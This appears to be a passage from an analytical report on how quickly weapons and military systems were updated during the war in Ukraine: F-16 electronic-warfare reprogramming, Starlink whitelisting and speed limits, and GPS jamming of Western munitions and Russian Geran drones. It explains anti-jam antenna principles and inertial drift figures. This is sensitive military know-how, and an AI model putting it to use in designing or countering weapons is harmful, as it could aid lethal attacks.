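The wing's work on the F-16s donated to Ukraine was closer to war. Its 68th Electronic Warfare Squadron had to prepare the aircraft's defences against Russian radars before delivery in the summer of 2024, and these defences included a system that the United States did not own. The squadron's chief engineer said that another reprogramming centre would probably have refused the work (Aronson, *Dominate the spectrum*).

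The squadron first spent two weeks using data from Denmark and Norway to learn how the system worked and how to reprogram it. It then sent some of its people abroad to a partner country's laboratory, where they wrote and tested the mission data file with foreign colleagues. DefenseScoop's *Air Force unit works to reprogram electronic warfare system on F-16s* notes that the squadron normally works from bases in the United States. Working in person with the equipment and the people who knew it presumably saved the engineers much correspondence.

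The only public figure is the two weeks it took to understand the system. Aronson doesn't say when the squadron received the task, how long it spent in the laboratory or when the first aircraft had the file, so the total time needed to reprogram an F-16 is unknown.

It isn't certain which system the engineers had to learn. Kyiv Post said it was almost certainly the ALQ-213(V), a Danish computer that connects an aircraft's sensors and defences. Militarnyi's *US modernizes electronic warfare systems on Ukrainian F-16s* pointed instead to two jammers, the AN/ALQ-131 and a Danish variant of the AN/ALQ-162. The squadron's director spoke of "a reprogrammed pod", which fits a jammer slightly better. Learning how a central computer coordinates several devices could be a very different job from learning how one jammer stores its threat data.

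The engineers also knew the delivery date in advance and were preparing the aircraft's first Ukrainian file, whereas a combat update begins with an unexpected failure. Later updates would be more useful evidence, because Ukraine was to send back data from combat and the squadron would use it to improve the files. None of the accounts gives the time for one of those updates.

Ukraine also depends on the United States for these updates. Euromaidan Press' *Will Trump stop Ukraine's F-16s from jamming Russian radars?* warned that American help with the jammers could end. If it did, the longest step in an update would be waiting for the American government to resume that help, however fast the engineers worked.

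### Faster tools and aircraft that learn

The wing has reported further progress since Rapid Raven, but mostly without saying how long the work takes. Its next commander, Colonel Larry Fenner Jr., told Air & Space Forces Magazine in late 2024 that reprogramming had historically happened once or twice a year. According to an official release, a squadron working on the Marine Corps' F-35s helped to halve a production timeline and "cut days off" its timeline. If both remarks describe the same work, production took days both before and after the change, since halving a job of several months would have saved far more time.

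Fenner was looking for software that could pick out unusual signals automatically, but hadn't found any that convinced him. Even if he had, his wing could only have recommended buying it. In Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025), he said the wing had in some cases halved the time it took to reprogram waveforms, the signals transmitted to disrupt enemy equipment. He didn't say how long it had taken before.

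Britain's Royal Air Force has reported that simple AI tools increased the speed of its analysis of large datasets from one type of front-line equipment by over 21,000 per cent, Bronk writes, making it more than 200 times as fast. This removes one bottleneck, but Bronk warns that the centres that write mission data will need similar investment, or the analysed data will wait there to be used.

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a test in Nevada that also shortened the writing step. An F-35 carried a trained AI model that identified radars and displayed the results to the pilot. After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new transmitters, retrained the model "within minutes" and loaded it for the next flight. The model supplemented the existing system, whose identifications the pilot also saw.

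Retraining the model took minutes, but the total time needed to get the data off the aircraft and the new model back onto it is unknown (Trevithick, 2026, *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*). Engineers on a test range can find out which radar was transmitting, but over enemy territory, correctly labeling a new signal may take much longer than teaching it to the model. A model retrained on a wrong label would learn the mistake just as quickly. The company did not report how it tested the retrained model.

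Lockheed Martin also says it sent over-the-air updates to American warships in the Red Sea so that they could counter drones and missiles. The ships were in combat and did not have to visit a port for the software. The company does not say how long any particular update took. Since 2024 it has said it aims to cut the work "from months to days, and eventually hours", Trevithick reports.

According to Bronk, the Air Force sent new threat data to an F-16 in flight during a 2021 test, though the test did not involve a front-line unit. People on the ground still had to prepare the data.

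The aircraft would have to update its own threat data to cut the time to seconds, which engineers call cognitive electronic warfare. A simple version follows complex instructions that engineers wrote beforehand. An advanced version uses machine learning to analyse a signal nobody has seen before, work out a response and transmit it during the same flight. Koslov called the technology "pretty far away" in 2023 and "a few years away" in 2024. Trevithick still described the advanced version as a "holy grail" in February 2026.

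Computing power is one obstacle, since training large models takes racks of servers and a fighter has little room. A single aircraft also may not hear an unfamiliar signal often enough to learn much from it. Bronk warns that if a jammer invents a new signal in mid-flight, nearby allies may take it for an enemy's. Allied aircraft treat unknown signals as possibly hostile, and the new one won't be on their lists of friendly signals.

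Self-reprogramming would also require earlier testing and approval, because nobody could review each new response before the jammer used it. Engineers would have to test the learning system itself, and commanders would have to approve whatever responses it might later produce, which is a much larger decision than approving one entry in a file.

### New data and new functions

For the F-35, these times are very different when engineers change the program instead of its data. *F-35 Lightning II*, by the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), covers three versions of the aircraft's main software. The first two each took 13 months from first test flight to release to units. The third, 30R08, first flew in December 2021 and was due for release in March 2023, but it still hadn't reached units at the end of September 2025, more than 45 months after its first flight.

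Engineers had planned three rounds of the software and needed at least 13. In the 2025 fiscal year alone, testers wrote 17 reports of faults in it, many of them in functions that had worked in earlier versions. This is a common risk when changing a large program, because a new function can break an old one that shares its code. A new entry in a mission data file can also cause problems, but engineers know what to test. They can play the new signal to the receiver to check that it is identified correctly, then play the old signals to check whether their identifications have changed.

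The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because 30R08 contains many functions besides electronic warfare and the F-35 is an unusually troubled programme. Its wider upgrade is running at least five years late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). A cheap drone has far less software and no crew on board, so its makers could add a function in much less than 45 months.

The three hours needed to update a mission data file are a poor guide to how quickly a military could add autonomous target selection. The receiver can already compare a signal with a list, and the jammer can already respond, so engineers only have to supply new data. The nearest equivalent would be updating a drone that already chooses its own targets so that it recognises one more type of vehicle. A drone that has never chosen its own targets needs a new function, and someone has to test how it behaves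 when there is also an ambulance on the road.

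## Starlink terminals and changes sent to every unit at once

A Starlink terminal is a small dish that connects its user to the internet through satellites. The American company SpaceX makes the terminals and runs the satellites, so it can change how every terminal in Ukraine works without anyone touching one. Mechanics, by contrast, load an F-35's new software one aircraft at a time.

Many Ukrainian weapons depend on Starlink terminals, though the terminals are not weapons themselves. The Hornet, an American-built attack drone that costs about $5,000, carries its own terminal. Pilots fly the Zozulia, an explosive drone the size of a small car, over satellite internet from control rooms anywhere in Ukraine (Farrell, 2026, *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways*). Soldiers also use terminals to send live drone video to headquarters and correct artillery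 fire. Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals in early 2026, according to The Insider's *No connection*.

### The jamming fix of 2022

SpaceX sent thousands of Starlink terminals to Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Its founder, Elon Musk, soon claimed that Russia had jammed some of them (Insinna, 2022, *SpaceX beating Russian jamming attack was 'eyewatering'*). On 20 April Dave Tremper, the Pentagon's director of electronic warfare, told a conference that Starlink had "slung a line of code and fixed it" the next day.

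Tremper was counting from the day the media reported the jamming, according to C4ISRNET's *SpaceX shut down a Russian electromagnetic warfare attack in Ukraine last month*. Tremper sounds less certain in a longer version of the quotation, in WBZ NewsRadio's *SpaceX 'Rapidly' Fought Off Russian Attempt To Jam Starlink Satellites* (2022): "almost the next day—I think it was, in fact, the next day". SpaceX's engineers may have seen the jamming and started responding well before any journalist heard of it, so the response probably took longer than a day, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

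SpaceX did not publish the technical change. The "line of code" may have been a single altered setting or a figure of speech, and Tremper didn't say how many terminals received it. The episode is good evidence that a company can respond to jamming within days, but it doesn't establish exactly how long the response took.

Tremper contrasted SpaceX with the US government, which has to analyse what happened, choose a fix and then arrange a contract to pay for it. SpaceX designs the terminals and employs the programmers, so it could start work without a contract.

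### Cutting off Russian terminals in 2026

Russian troops were using smuggled Starlink terminals by 2023. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that cutting off service near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's own drones, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). The two sides' terminals were hard to tell apart because Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers had bought many of theirs privately, and only about half of the terminals in the country had come through official channels.

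In autumn 2025, Rubicon, a Russian military drone unit, began fitting Starlink terminals to large numbers of cheap attack drones that could strike vehicles 20 to 80 km behind Ukrainian lines. On 27 January 2026, a drone reportedly steered through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Two days later Fedorov, by then defence minister, said his team had contacted SpaceX within hours of such drones appearing over Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Defense Ministry working with SpaceX to solve Russian use of Starlink*. Rubicon had been posting videos of these strikes since late 2025, so either Fedorov was counting from a later sighting or the talks had already lasted weeks.

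By 31 January, SpaceX had imposed a speed limit on terminals. A terminal that moved faster than 90 km/h for two minutes would restart and lose its connection. Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* gives the limit as 75 km/h. A drone flying at 120 km/h covers only four kilometres in two minutes, so the limit made long flights very difficult. But it didn't affect terminals in Russian trenches and command posts, and it applied to Ukrainian drones too. Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser* reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Fedorov, called it a temporary emergency measure.

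The lasting measure was a whitelist that would let only approved terminals connect. Fedorov announced it on 2 February. Soldiers submitted their terminals' identification numbers through DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system. The first list included every terminal submitted by 23:59 on 3 February, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification*.

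Russian terminals stopped working along almost the entire front on the evening of 4 February, an officer of Ukraine's 12th Azov Brigade said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown*. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026) instead dates the cut-off to 5 February, and ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* dates it to 1 February, when only the speed limit was in force. Musk posted on 1 February that SpaceX's steps seemed to "have worked", three days before most Russian users lost their connection.

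There are several reasonable starting points for timing this change:

| Start of the count | Time until the cut-off on 4 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fedorov warns against a cut-off, February 2024 | About two years |
| Rubicon fits terminals to attack drones, autumn 2025 | Two to five months |
| A drone hits the train, 27 January | Eight days |
| Fedorov announces the contact with SpaceX, 29 January | Six days |
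| Fedorov announces the whitelist, 2 February | Two days |
| The first list closes, end of 3 February | Less than a day |

Blocking the terminals took less than a day, but Ukraine took far longer to decide that the benefit was worth the risk to its own units. After that decision, most of the work was collecting serial numbers.

### Users cut off by mistake, and Russian workarounds

Some Ukrainian units also lost their connections. A soldier told Politico that the block had disconnected military terminals that had not yet been registered, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*. ArmyInform's *Russians Face a Frontline Catastrophe After Starlink Shutdown* (2026) reported Beskrestnov as saying that the block affected only units that had been slow to submit lists of their private terminals. Most users had registered in time, but neither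 official said how many hadn't.

Restoring a wrongly blocked terminal took longer than blocking it. SpaceX and the ministry updated the list once a day, and the ministry told users to wait up to 48 hours. Users could not check whether their terminal was on the list. Civilians had to register in person, a rule meant to stop collaborators from registering terminals remotely for Russian troops. Russian strikes had cut power to many registration offices, and queues formed there early in the morning.

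Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by about 75 per cent from 4 February and did not recover, according to Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection*. The article presents this as a sign that Russia had found no way around the block. The figure combines traffic from Russian soldiers, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians, so it can't show how much of the lost traffic was Russian.

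The effect on the fighting is also hard to measure. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, and the drop began two days before the cut-off. The effect on drones is clearer, because at the start of February Rubicon stopped posting videos of strikes deep behind Ukrainian lines.

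Russian forces tried to get terminals back onto the list by paying Ukrainians to register them. Ukrainian officials said Russians were also blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals. One Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. When Ukraine catches someone registering a terminal for Russian forces, it blocks every terminal that person has registered. A Ukrainian hacker group offered fake registrations and collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in fees.

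Other Russian units replaced Starlink with cables, radio relays and dishes for Russia's own Yamal satellites. By 9 February, five days after the cut-off, Beskrestnov reported mass deliveries of Russian satellite terminals to the front. These dishes are large and slow, and wind easily knocks them out of alignment. By Ukrainian estimates, Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its command system. In June 2026, the Institute for the Study of War still thought Russian forces were struggling to adapt, according to 24 Канал's *Потеря Starlink для россиян играет на руку Украине*.

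### The speed limit on Ukraine's own drones

Ukraine's military got around the February speed limit with special accounts on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. On the night of 14 October 2026, terminals with these accounts began losing connection in flight, at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h depending on the unit, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026).

Militarnyi reported that the threshold rose to 160 km/h on 15 October. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) gives a different order: 160 km/h at first, 60 to 80 km/h the next day and a higher threshold the day after. In both accounts, the threshold changed more than once within about two days.

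On 24 October Ukraine's new defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, said that connections were stable above 400 km/h again (ABC News, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*, 2026). The limit was back by 12 November (Zoria, *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, 2026). In *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026), a senior member of the Ukrainian military said on 27 November that the limit applied only over Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. Another military source said units had lost very large numbers of drones on some missions and cancelled others.

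It is still unclear who ordered the limit. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the order came from the White House, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026). President Trump denied giving it, and the secretaries of state and defence denied that the administration was involved. Musk said the US government controls Starshield. In November, President Zelensky said SpaceX had denied that any restrictions existed and had blamed "some kind of technical issue", according to Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026).

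In October Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department of a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army, also thought a software glitch was possible. A limit that follows the line of Russian control is harder to explain as an accident. Still, Ukrainian units had no access to the system and could learn the current limit only by flying a drone faster until it lost its connection.

### How a remote change reaches a large fleet

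A company can change how a connected device works either by altering a record on its own computers, such as a list of approved terminals, or by sending new software to the device.

Changing a central record affects the whole fleet almost at once, including devices that are switched off. A terminal that was in a warehouse on 4 February would be blocked when somebody next turned it on. The ministry told owners of such terminals that they could still register them to get them working. Lyukov's description suggests that exemptions from the speed limit work similarly, because they belong to the user's account rather than to a particular dish.

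A faulty update sent to every device at once could disable thousands of them. Engineers therefore often use a staged release, in which they update a small group, watch for problems and then update larger groups. If a company has 100,000 terminals and an update stops one in 200 from restarting, updating them all together would disable 500. Updating 1,000 first would disable about five, and the company could then halt the release.

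A small first group can easily miss a rarer fault. If the update disables one terminal in 5,000, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the first 1,000 will fail. Some faults appear only in certain conditions. The Patriot clock error would not have shown up in an hour of monitoring, and a fault that appears only above 100 km/h won't show up on terminals fixed to roofs. Each stage of a release also takes time, and SpaceX had little of it if it really wrote and sent its 2022 fix within a day. However, a bad update does less harm to terminals that the enemy is already jamming.

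The usual protection against a bad update is rollback. The device keeps the old software in a separate part of its memory and returns to it if the new version fails to start or can't reach the network. This can restore a terminal, but it may come too late for a drone that was using the terminal to fly. Rollback also doesn't help when the software works as intended but the whitelist is wrong. A unit missing from the whitelist had to report the problem some other way, because it normally reached headquarters through its terminal.

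A device that is off doesn't get new software until it next connects, and it may then need time to download the update just when its crew wants to use the device. Until then, the fleet runs several versions of the software, and engineers have to make sure those versions work together.

Starlink can be changed quickly largely because one company controls it. Its users can't refuse a change or keep the old version, whereas US Air Force commanders can decide not to load a new file. One error or order can therefore affect every Starlink user. Technical outages disrupted Ukrainian operations in the summer of 2025, and in autumn 2022 Musk ordered a shutdown during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region, according to The Insider. In February 2026, an American engineer serving with a Ukrainian Azov battalion warned that Musk "could just as easily switch off Ukraine's command and control".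 The limits on Ukraine's own drones began eight months later.

### Weapons without power or a connection

Starlink terminals are unusually easy to change remotely because they work only when they have power and are connected to SpaceX's network. Many weapons have neither power nor a connection most of the time. A missile may sit in a sealed container for years, and a depot may store drones without batteries. Someone has to take such a weapon out, power it up and connect it before updating it, so an over-the-air update saves little work.

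Armies also keep weapons off networks deliberately. An enemy might be able to break into a weapon that accepts software by radio, so its owner may require updates by cable. Near the front, crews may have orders not to transmit because the enemy can locate a radio signal and attack its source. An army could broadcast an update to weapons that receive without transmitting, but it wouldn't know which ones had received the whole file. Commanders would have to plan as if some of their weapons still had the old software.

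A drone with its own terminal is easier to reach, but SpaceX controls only the terminal on a Hornet. Another company, Perennial Autonomy, makes the drone, and it would need a way to send software through the terminal to the drone's other computers to change how the drone flies or attacks. Crews could then update each drone during the checks before launch, since a 500-megabyte file takes 80 seconds to download at 50 megabits per second. An army wouldn't have to update the drones still in storage, so it could use the new software on every mission long before it had updated its whole stock.

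The restrictions of 2026 removed or restored functions the terminals already had, so they are a good guide to how fast an army could enable an existing function on connected drones, but not to how long it would take to build a new one, such as the swarm software that some companies promise as a later update. Jamming makes even enabling a function harder, because autonomous target selection is most useful when a drone has lost contact with its operator and so can't receive permission to use it. An army would have to store the permission on board before take-off.

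## Satellite-guided weapons under jamming on both sides

Unlike a Starlink terminal, a guided bomb has no network connection, and it flies only once, so nobody can fix it after it misses. Jamming of satellite navigation has forced both sides in Ukraine to change such weapons. Russian jammers made many American GPS-guided shells, rockets and bombs miss. Ukrainian jammers send many of Russia's Geran drones off course. The Geran is Russia's version of the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target.

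### What a weapon loses without satellites

A GPS receiver needs signals from at least four satellites to work out its position, and these signals are extremely weak after travelling about 20,000 km. Estimates by the electronic-warfare analyst Thomas Withington in RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* (2023) imply that the signal from a Zhitel, a Russian army jammer, would be more than ten million times as strong as the GPS signal 30 km away from the jammer. American weapons can use an encrypted GPS signal, which helps them reject imitations but doesn't help if the jammer drowns out the real signal.

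Most of these weapons have a backup called inertial navigation. Sensors measure every acceleration and turn, and a computer adds them up to estimate where the weapon is. Nobody can jam this, but the errors add up too. If a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error grows with the square of the time, reaching 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. Satellite signals normally correct the error before it grows.

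The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. It receives the target's coordinates before release and steers with tail fins. The bomb typically lands within five metres of the target with GPS and within 30 metres without it. Ukraine received a winged version, the JDAM-ER, which can glide for up to 80 km, giving navigation errors more time to grow without GPS.

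GMLRS rockets, which Ukraine fires from American HIMARS launcher trucks, normally land within about three metres of the target. Jamming can make them miss by 15 metres or more. That may not matter against an ammunition depot, but a Ukrainian official pointed out that a rocket landing ten metres from a pontoon bridge falls in the water.

Excalibur is a guided artillery shell with a range of roughly 24 to 38 km. The gun crew programs in the target's coordinates, and the shell has to pick up satellite signals after the shock of being fired. A jammer near the target can therefore interfere with those signals when the shell has little time left to correct its course.

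### How far Excalibur's accuracy fell

In May 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential assessments that Ukraine's military command wrote between autumn 2023 and April 2024. According to the assessments, more than half of Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023, but the share fell below 10 per cent over the next several months. The Ukrainian analysts blamed GPS jamming.

The analysts based these rates on visual observation. They warned that crews fired far fewer shells later in the study and that many of those went unobserved, so the exact success rate was unclear. Even a small sample could show a real collapse. If observers saw only 20 of the late shells land and counted one hit, for example, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25 per cent. But if the rate had still been 50 per cent, the chance of seeing one hit or none would be about one in 50,000. This assumes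 that the observed shells were typical. If crews saved their last shells for important targets, which Russia probably protected with more jammers, shells fired elsewhere might have done better.

Something besides satellite jamming may have contributed to the decline. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that did not use GPS, and nobody explained why.

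By another estimate, the decline was much faster. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur's success rate had dropped from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks. Patt's data came from Jack Watling, a researcher at RUSI, according to The War Zone's *JDAM-ER Winged Bombs With Seekers That Home In On GPS Jammers*. The two accounts agree on how poorly the shell performed by the end. If the decline took six weeks, any fix that takes three months would arrive after the shell had become nearly useless.

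A senior Ukrainian official said Ukraine had told Washington about the problem and received no response. The United States stopped supplying the shells around November 2023. By then, crews had largely stopped using them, partly because each one needed time-consuming calculations and programming.

The U.S. Army has described work to help Excalibur shells, in production and already in service, cope with GPS jamming, without saying when Ukraine might get the improved shells. The manufacturer is also developing a version with a three-mode seeker, a sensor that finds the target itself. This makes the shell less reliant on coordinates but requires new hardware that can survive being fired from a gun. *EXCALIBUR HTK variant passes key seeker test* (Molinelli, 2025) reported that the seeker passed a design test in 2025. That was about two years after the original shell's accuracy collapsed, and the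 new shell was still in development.

### Repairs to American rockets and bombs

HIMARS reached Ukraine in the summer of 2022, and a drone pilot on the eastern front first noticed significant jamming of its rockets that November. By May 2023 the United States was updating software in both the launchers' targeting system and the rockets, according to Marquardt, Bertrand and Cohen, in *Russia’s jamming of US-provided rocket systems complicates Ukraine’s war effort*. A senior Pentagon official described "constant tweaking" and said the latest updates had come that week. This shows that updates were frequent but not how long any of them took.

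Updating the launchers was a much smaller job than updating the rockets. Ukraine had 18 HIMARS and ten similar launchers from other allies, but it had fired about 9,500 rockets by February 2023. At the Pentagon official's rate of 18 a day, crews with a stock of 1,000 old rockets would take 56 days to reach the first updated one if engineers updated only newly delivered rockets and crews used the old ones first.

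A US official said there were a limited number of ways to modify the launchers and rockets, so the Americans also helped Ukraine find and destroy the jammers. Defense One reported in December 2023 that Russia had changed its jamming after the early workarounds, and the Americans had to find new ones. By May 2024 the Americans were adding equipment to help the launchers determine their own location. Ukrainian officials disagreed about how well this had worked. One said HIMARS had become "completely ineffective" in the second year of the war, while the command still considered its rockets effective.

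The JDAM has a clearer timeline. Ukraine began using it in February 2023, and within weeks bombs were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 km. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance systems in May, about three months after the bomb's introduction. Russia then increased its jamming, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July. The improvement lasted about two months, though the hit rate was above 60 per cent for much of the year. The Washington Post calls the change a "patch", which suggests software, but also says the manufacturers delivered improved systems, which could mean new parts.

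The largest JDAM misses far exceed the 30 metres expected from inertial navigation. Withington described how a jammer could rebroadcast an altered GPS signal to give the bomb a false position, which might explain some of these misses. Ukraine's Soviet-era jets released the bombs using special pylons and tablet computers, and this arrangement may also have contributed. An inertial system that starts with a slightly wrong position or direction will keep that error.

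In spring 2024 the US Air Force ordered another modification for the JDAM-ER, a seeker that steers the bomb towards the GPS jammer. The $23.6 million contract, published by Defense Daily, covered fitting the seekers to existing wing kits, with completion expected by October 2025, about 17 months later. Some may have arrived sooner. The munitions archive OSMP has a photograph dated December 2023 of a JDAM-ER with an extra seeker in its nose, which its analysts think may be connected to this programme.

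The Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB) took longer to fix than the first JDAM repair. It is a GBU-39, a small American glide bomb, launched from the ground by a rocket motor. Ukraine started using it in early 2024, and in May a source cited in *Ukraine's long-range glide bomb blunted by Russian jamming* (Stone, 2024) said Boeing would need months to fix the weapon's vulnerability to jamming. An upgraded version was ready to return nearly ten months later. Engineers had reinforced connections inside the weapon and test-fired 19 of the bombs, two people told Reuters (*US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles*, 2025). The two people expected it back in use within days because a stockpile was already in Europe.

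Jamming was probably only part of the GLSDB's trouble. The GLSDB carries the GBU-39 bomb, and nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39s dropped from aircraft hit their targets. The bomb's small surface, which the Ukrainian analysts thought made it hard to detect and intercept, can't explain the difference because both versions share it. The cause must be something else, such as the rocket launch or the longer flight. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, blamed jamming along with tactical and logistical problems for the failure of an unnamed weapon that experts took to be the GLSDB. He said soldiers who are sent a weapon that doesn't work will try it three times and then throw it aside.

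| Weapon | Change | Parts or software | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMLRS and its launchers | Repeated updates | Software | Not published for any one update |
| GMLRS launchers | Extra equipment for finding their location | New parts, probably with software | Not published |
| JDAM-ER | Improved guidance | Unclear | About 3 months from the bomb's introduction |
| JDAM-ER | Seeker that homes in on jammers | Both | About 17 months planned from the contract |
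| GLSDB | Reinforced internal connections | New parts, perhaps also software | Nearly 10 months from the first reports of jamming |
| Excalibur | New three-mode seeker | Both | Still in development in 2025 |

A US defence official told The Washington Post that solutions sometimes came within hours or days, but gave no examples. That speed is plausible for a software setting or a change in tactics. The cases with known dates took months, and most of them involved physical changes. Jamming had evidently not made the JDAM worthless, since the US government approved the sale of another 1,532 kits to Ukraine in May 2026 (Jennings, *Ukraine conflict*).

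### More antenna elements for the Geran

A bomb may need its inertial backup for only a minute or two, but a Geran drone can fly for hours. Over that time, its inertial navigation errors would grow far too large without some outside reference, so Russia has put much of its effort into keeping the satellite signal.

The main defense against jamming is an antenna with several receiving elements set slightly apart. A jammer's signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment. A processor adjusts and combines the signals from the elements so that the jammer's signal cancels out, while satellite signals from other directions remain. An antenna can cancel one fewer jammer than it has elements, so one with four elements can cancel three jammers in different directions, and one with eight can cancel seven.

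*From Shahed to Geran* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces the drone's development. The table combines the paper's dates with later reports of parts found in autumn 2026. It counts every new antenna as both parts and software because each needs a program to combine its elements.

| First reported | Change | Parts or software |
|---|---|---|
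| September 2022 | Iranian receiver with 4 elements | Original equipment |
| Mid-2023 | Russian Kometa antenna with 4 elements | Both |
| November 2023 | Mobile phone modem taped to one drone | Mainly parts |
| January 2025 | Chinese antenna with 8 elements in a circle | Both |
| March 2025 | Chinese antenna with 16 elements in two rings | Both |
| By June 2025 | Chinese antenna with 16 elements in a square; Kometas with 8 and 12 | Both |
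| Summer 2025 | Radios that relay signals between drones | Both |
| End of 2025 | Kometa with 16 elements | Both |
| Autumn 2026 | Antenna with 32 elements | Both |
| Autumn 2026 | Image-based navigation and a magnetic sensor on the Geran-4 | Both |

These are the dates when someone reported each part, usually after examining wreckage, so Russia may have used the parts earlier. Hardware changes are also much easier to spot in wreckage than software changes. An investigator can count the elements on an antenna, but a new program on the same chip looks no different from the outside. Russia may have updated the Geran's software many times without outsiders noticing.

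New antenna designs appeared more often after January 2025. The eight-element antenna of that month came about 18 months after the four-element Kometa, and later designs followed every two or three months. In September 2026, Ukraine expected Gerans with 20-element antennas to appear that same month, according to *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026). By 9 October, Gerans were carrying 32-element antennas, 24 Канал reported.

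Adding antenna elements does not help if the design is bad. By March 2024 other Russian weapons carried an eight-element Kometa that apparently consisted of two four-element modules side by side. An apparent Russian technical report attributed Ukraine's success against Gerans that spring to a flaw in this design. The monthly interception rate had risen from 77 per cent in February to 97 per cent in May. The report recommended arranging eight elements in a circle, and Gerans were flying with such an antenna by January 2025, about eight months after the interception rate peaked. However, CSIS could not establish that the Geran had ever carried the flawed model. The interception rate also includes drones that Ukraine shot down, so the rise may have had little to do with antennas.

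The CSIS researchers conclude that Russia takes weeks to turn operators' needs into delivered changes. Their most precise evidence is a Geran that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025, one week after workers had installed its satellite receiver. The receiver reached the front quickly, but that doesn't show how long engineers had spent designing it or when they had first learned of the problem it addressed. The intervals between successive antennas suggest that a response usually took months.

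### Twice as many jammers

Intelligence officials and experts said in November 2026 that Ukraine needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed (Livingstone, 2026, *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming*). This is consistent with the antennas' capacity, since a 16-element antenna can cancel 15 jammers and a 32-element antenna can cancel 31, which raises the number needed to overwhelm the antenna from 16 to 32.

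The experts may have calculated the estimate from the number of elements rather than measured it in the field, so this agreement doesn't confirm it. One group of jammers affects every drone within range, so Ukraine doesn't need 32 jammers for each drone. But the jammers have to be in different directions from the drone, and two next to each other count as little more than one. Doubling the number of useful jammers therefore means finding, supplying and protecting many more sites.

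The bigger antenna has drawbacks for Russia too. A 32-element model from a supplier of Russian drone antennas is 39 cm square, weighs up to 6.5 kg and uses up to 90 watts, according to Militarnyi's *Supplier of CRPA Antennas for Russian Drones Unveils New 32-Element Model*. A Geran's warhead often weighs around 50 kg, so the antenna noticeably reduces what else the drone can carry.

Jamming still worked in early 2026 despite the previous year's antennas. A Ukrainian Air Force official said then that electronic warfare neutralised nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks. Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk in December that any advantage gained is temporary.

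### Relays and pictures of the ground

Russia has also tried to depend less on satellites. The drone that carried a phone modem in November 2023 was an improvised experiment, with the modem in a 3D-printed box beside a power bank. Ukrainian analysts thought the modem reported the drone's position over the Ukrainian phone network, so that Russia could see where drones disappeared and send later ones around those areas. By early 2025 the factory had replaced this setup with a standard unit containing a small computer and two modems, and by June, about 19 months after the first experiment, almost all Gerans had one.

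Mesh radios spread faster, in roughly half a year. Russia began fitting a Chinese model in the summer of 2025, and every series of Geran drone used the network by early 2026. A mesh network passes signals from one radio to the next, so an operator can control a drone and see through its camera far beyond the range of a single transmitter. The operator can then correct the drone's course by eye when satellite navigation fails.

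This change depended on wide coverage because a mesh radio is of little use until other drones nearby have one, whereas a better antenna helps even the first drone that carries it. In September 2026 Russia released video of a strike on a business centre in Kyiv. A second drone circled nearly three kilometres above the site, relaying signals to the attacking drone and filming it, according to *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026). The RAND researcher Michael Bohnert told Moroziuk that the basic technology was 15 years old and that the hard part was making it work over long distances with everything moving.

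Ukraine can try to jam the mesh link because it is still a radio signal, but image-based navigation needs no signal. A camera photographs the ground, and a computer finds the best match on a stored map. The drone uses this match to work out its position and correct the error that its inertial system has built up. Britain's Storm Shadow missile similarly matches the terrain below it to an internal map, which is one reason Ukrainian officials considered it less vulnerable to jamming than weapons that rely only on GPS.

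Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the jet-powered Geran-4 received such a system, called Susanin, in the autumn of 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Geran-4 Gets Russian Engine and New Navigation System* (2026). A new magnetic sensor also reduces the drift of the drone's inertial system. Russia had been using the Geran-4 since May, according to dev.ua's *GUR showed what the new Shahed jet — Geran-4 — consists of*, so the upgrade came about five months after the drone's first strikes.

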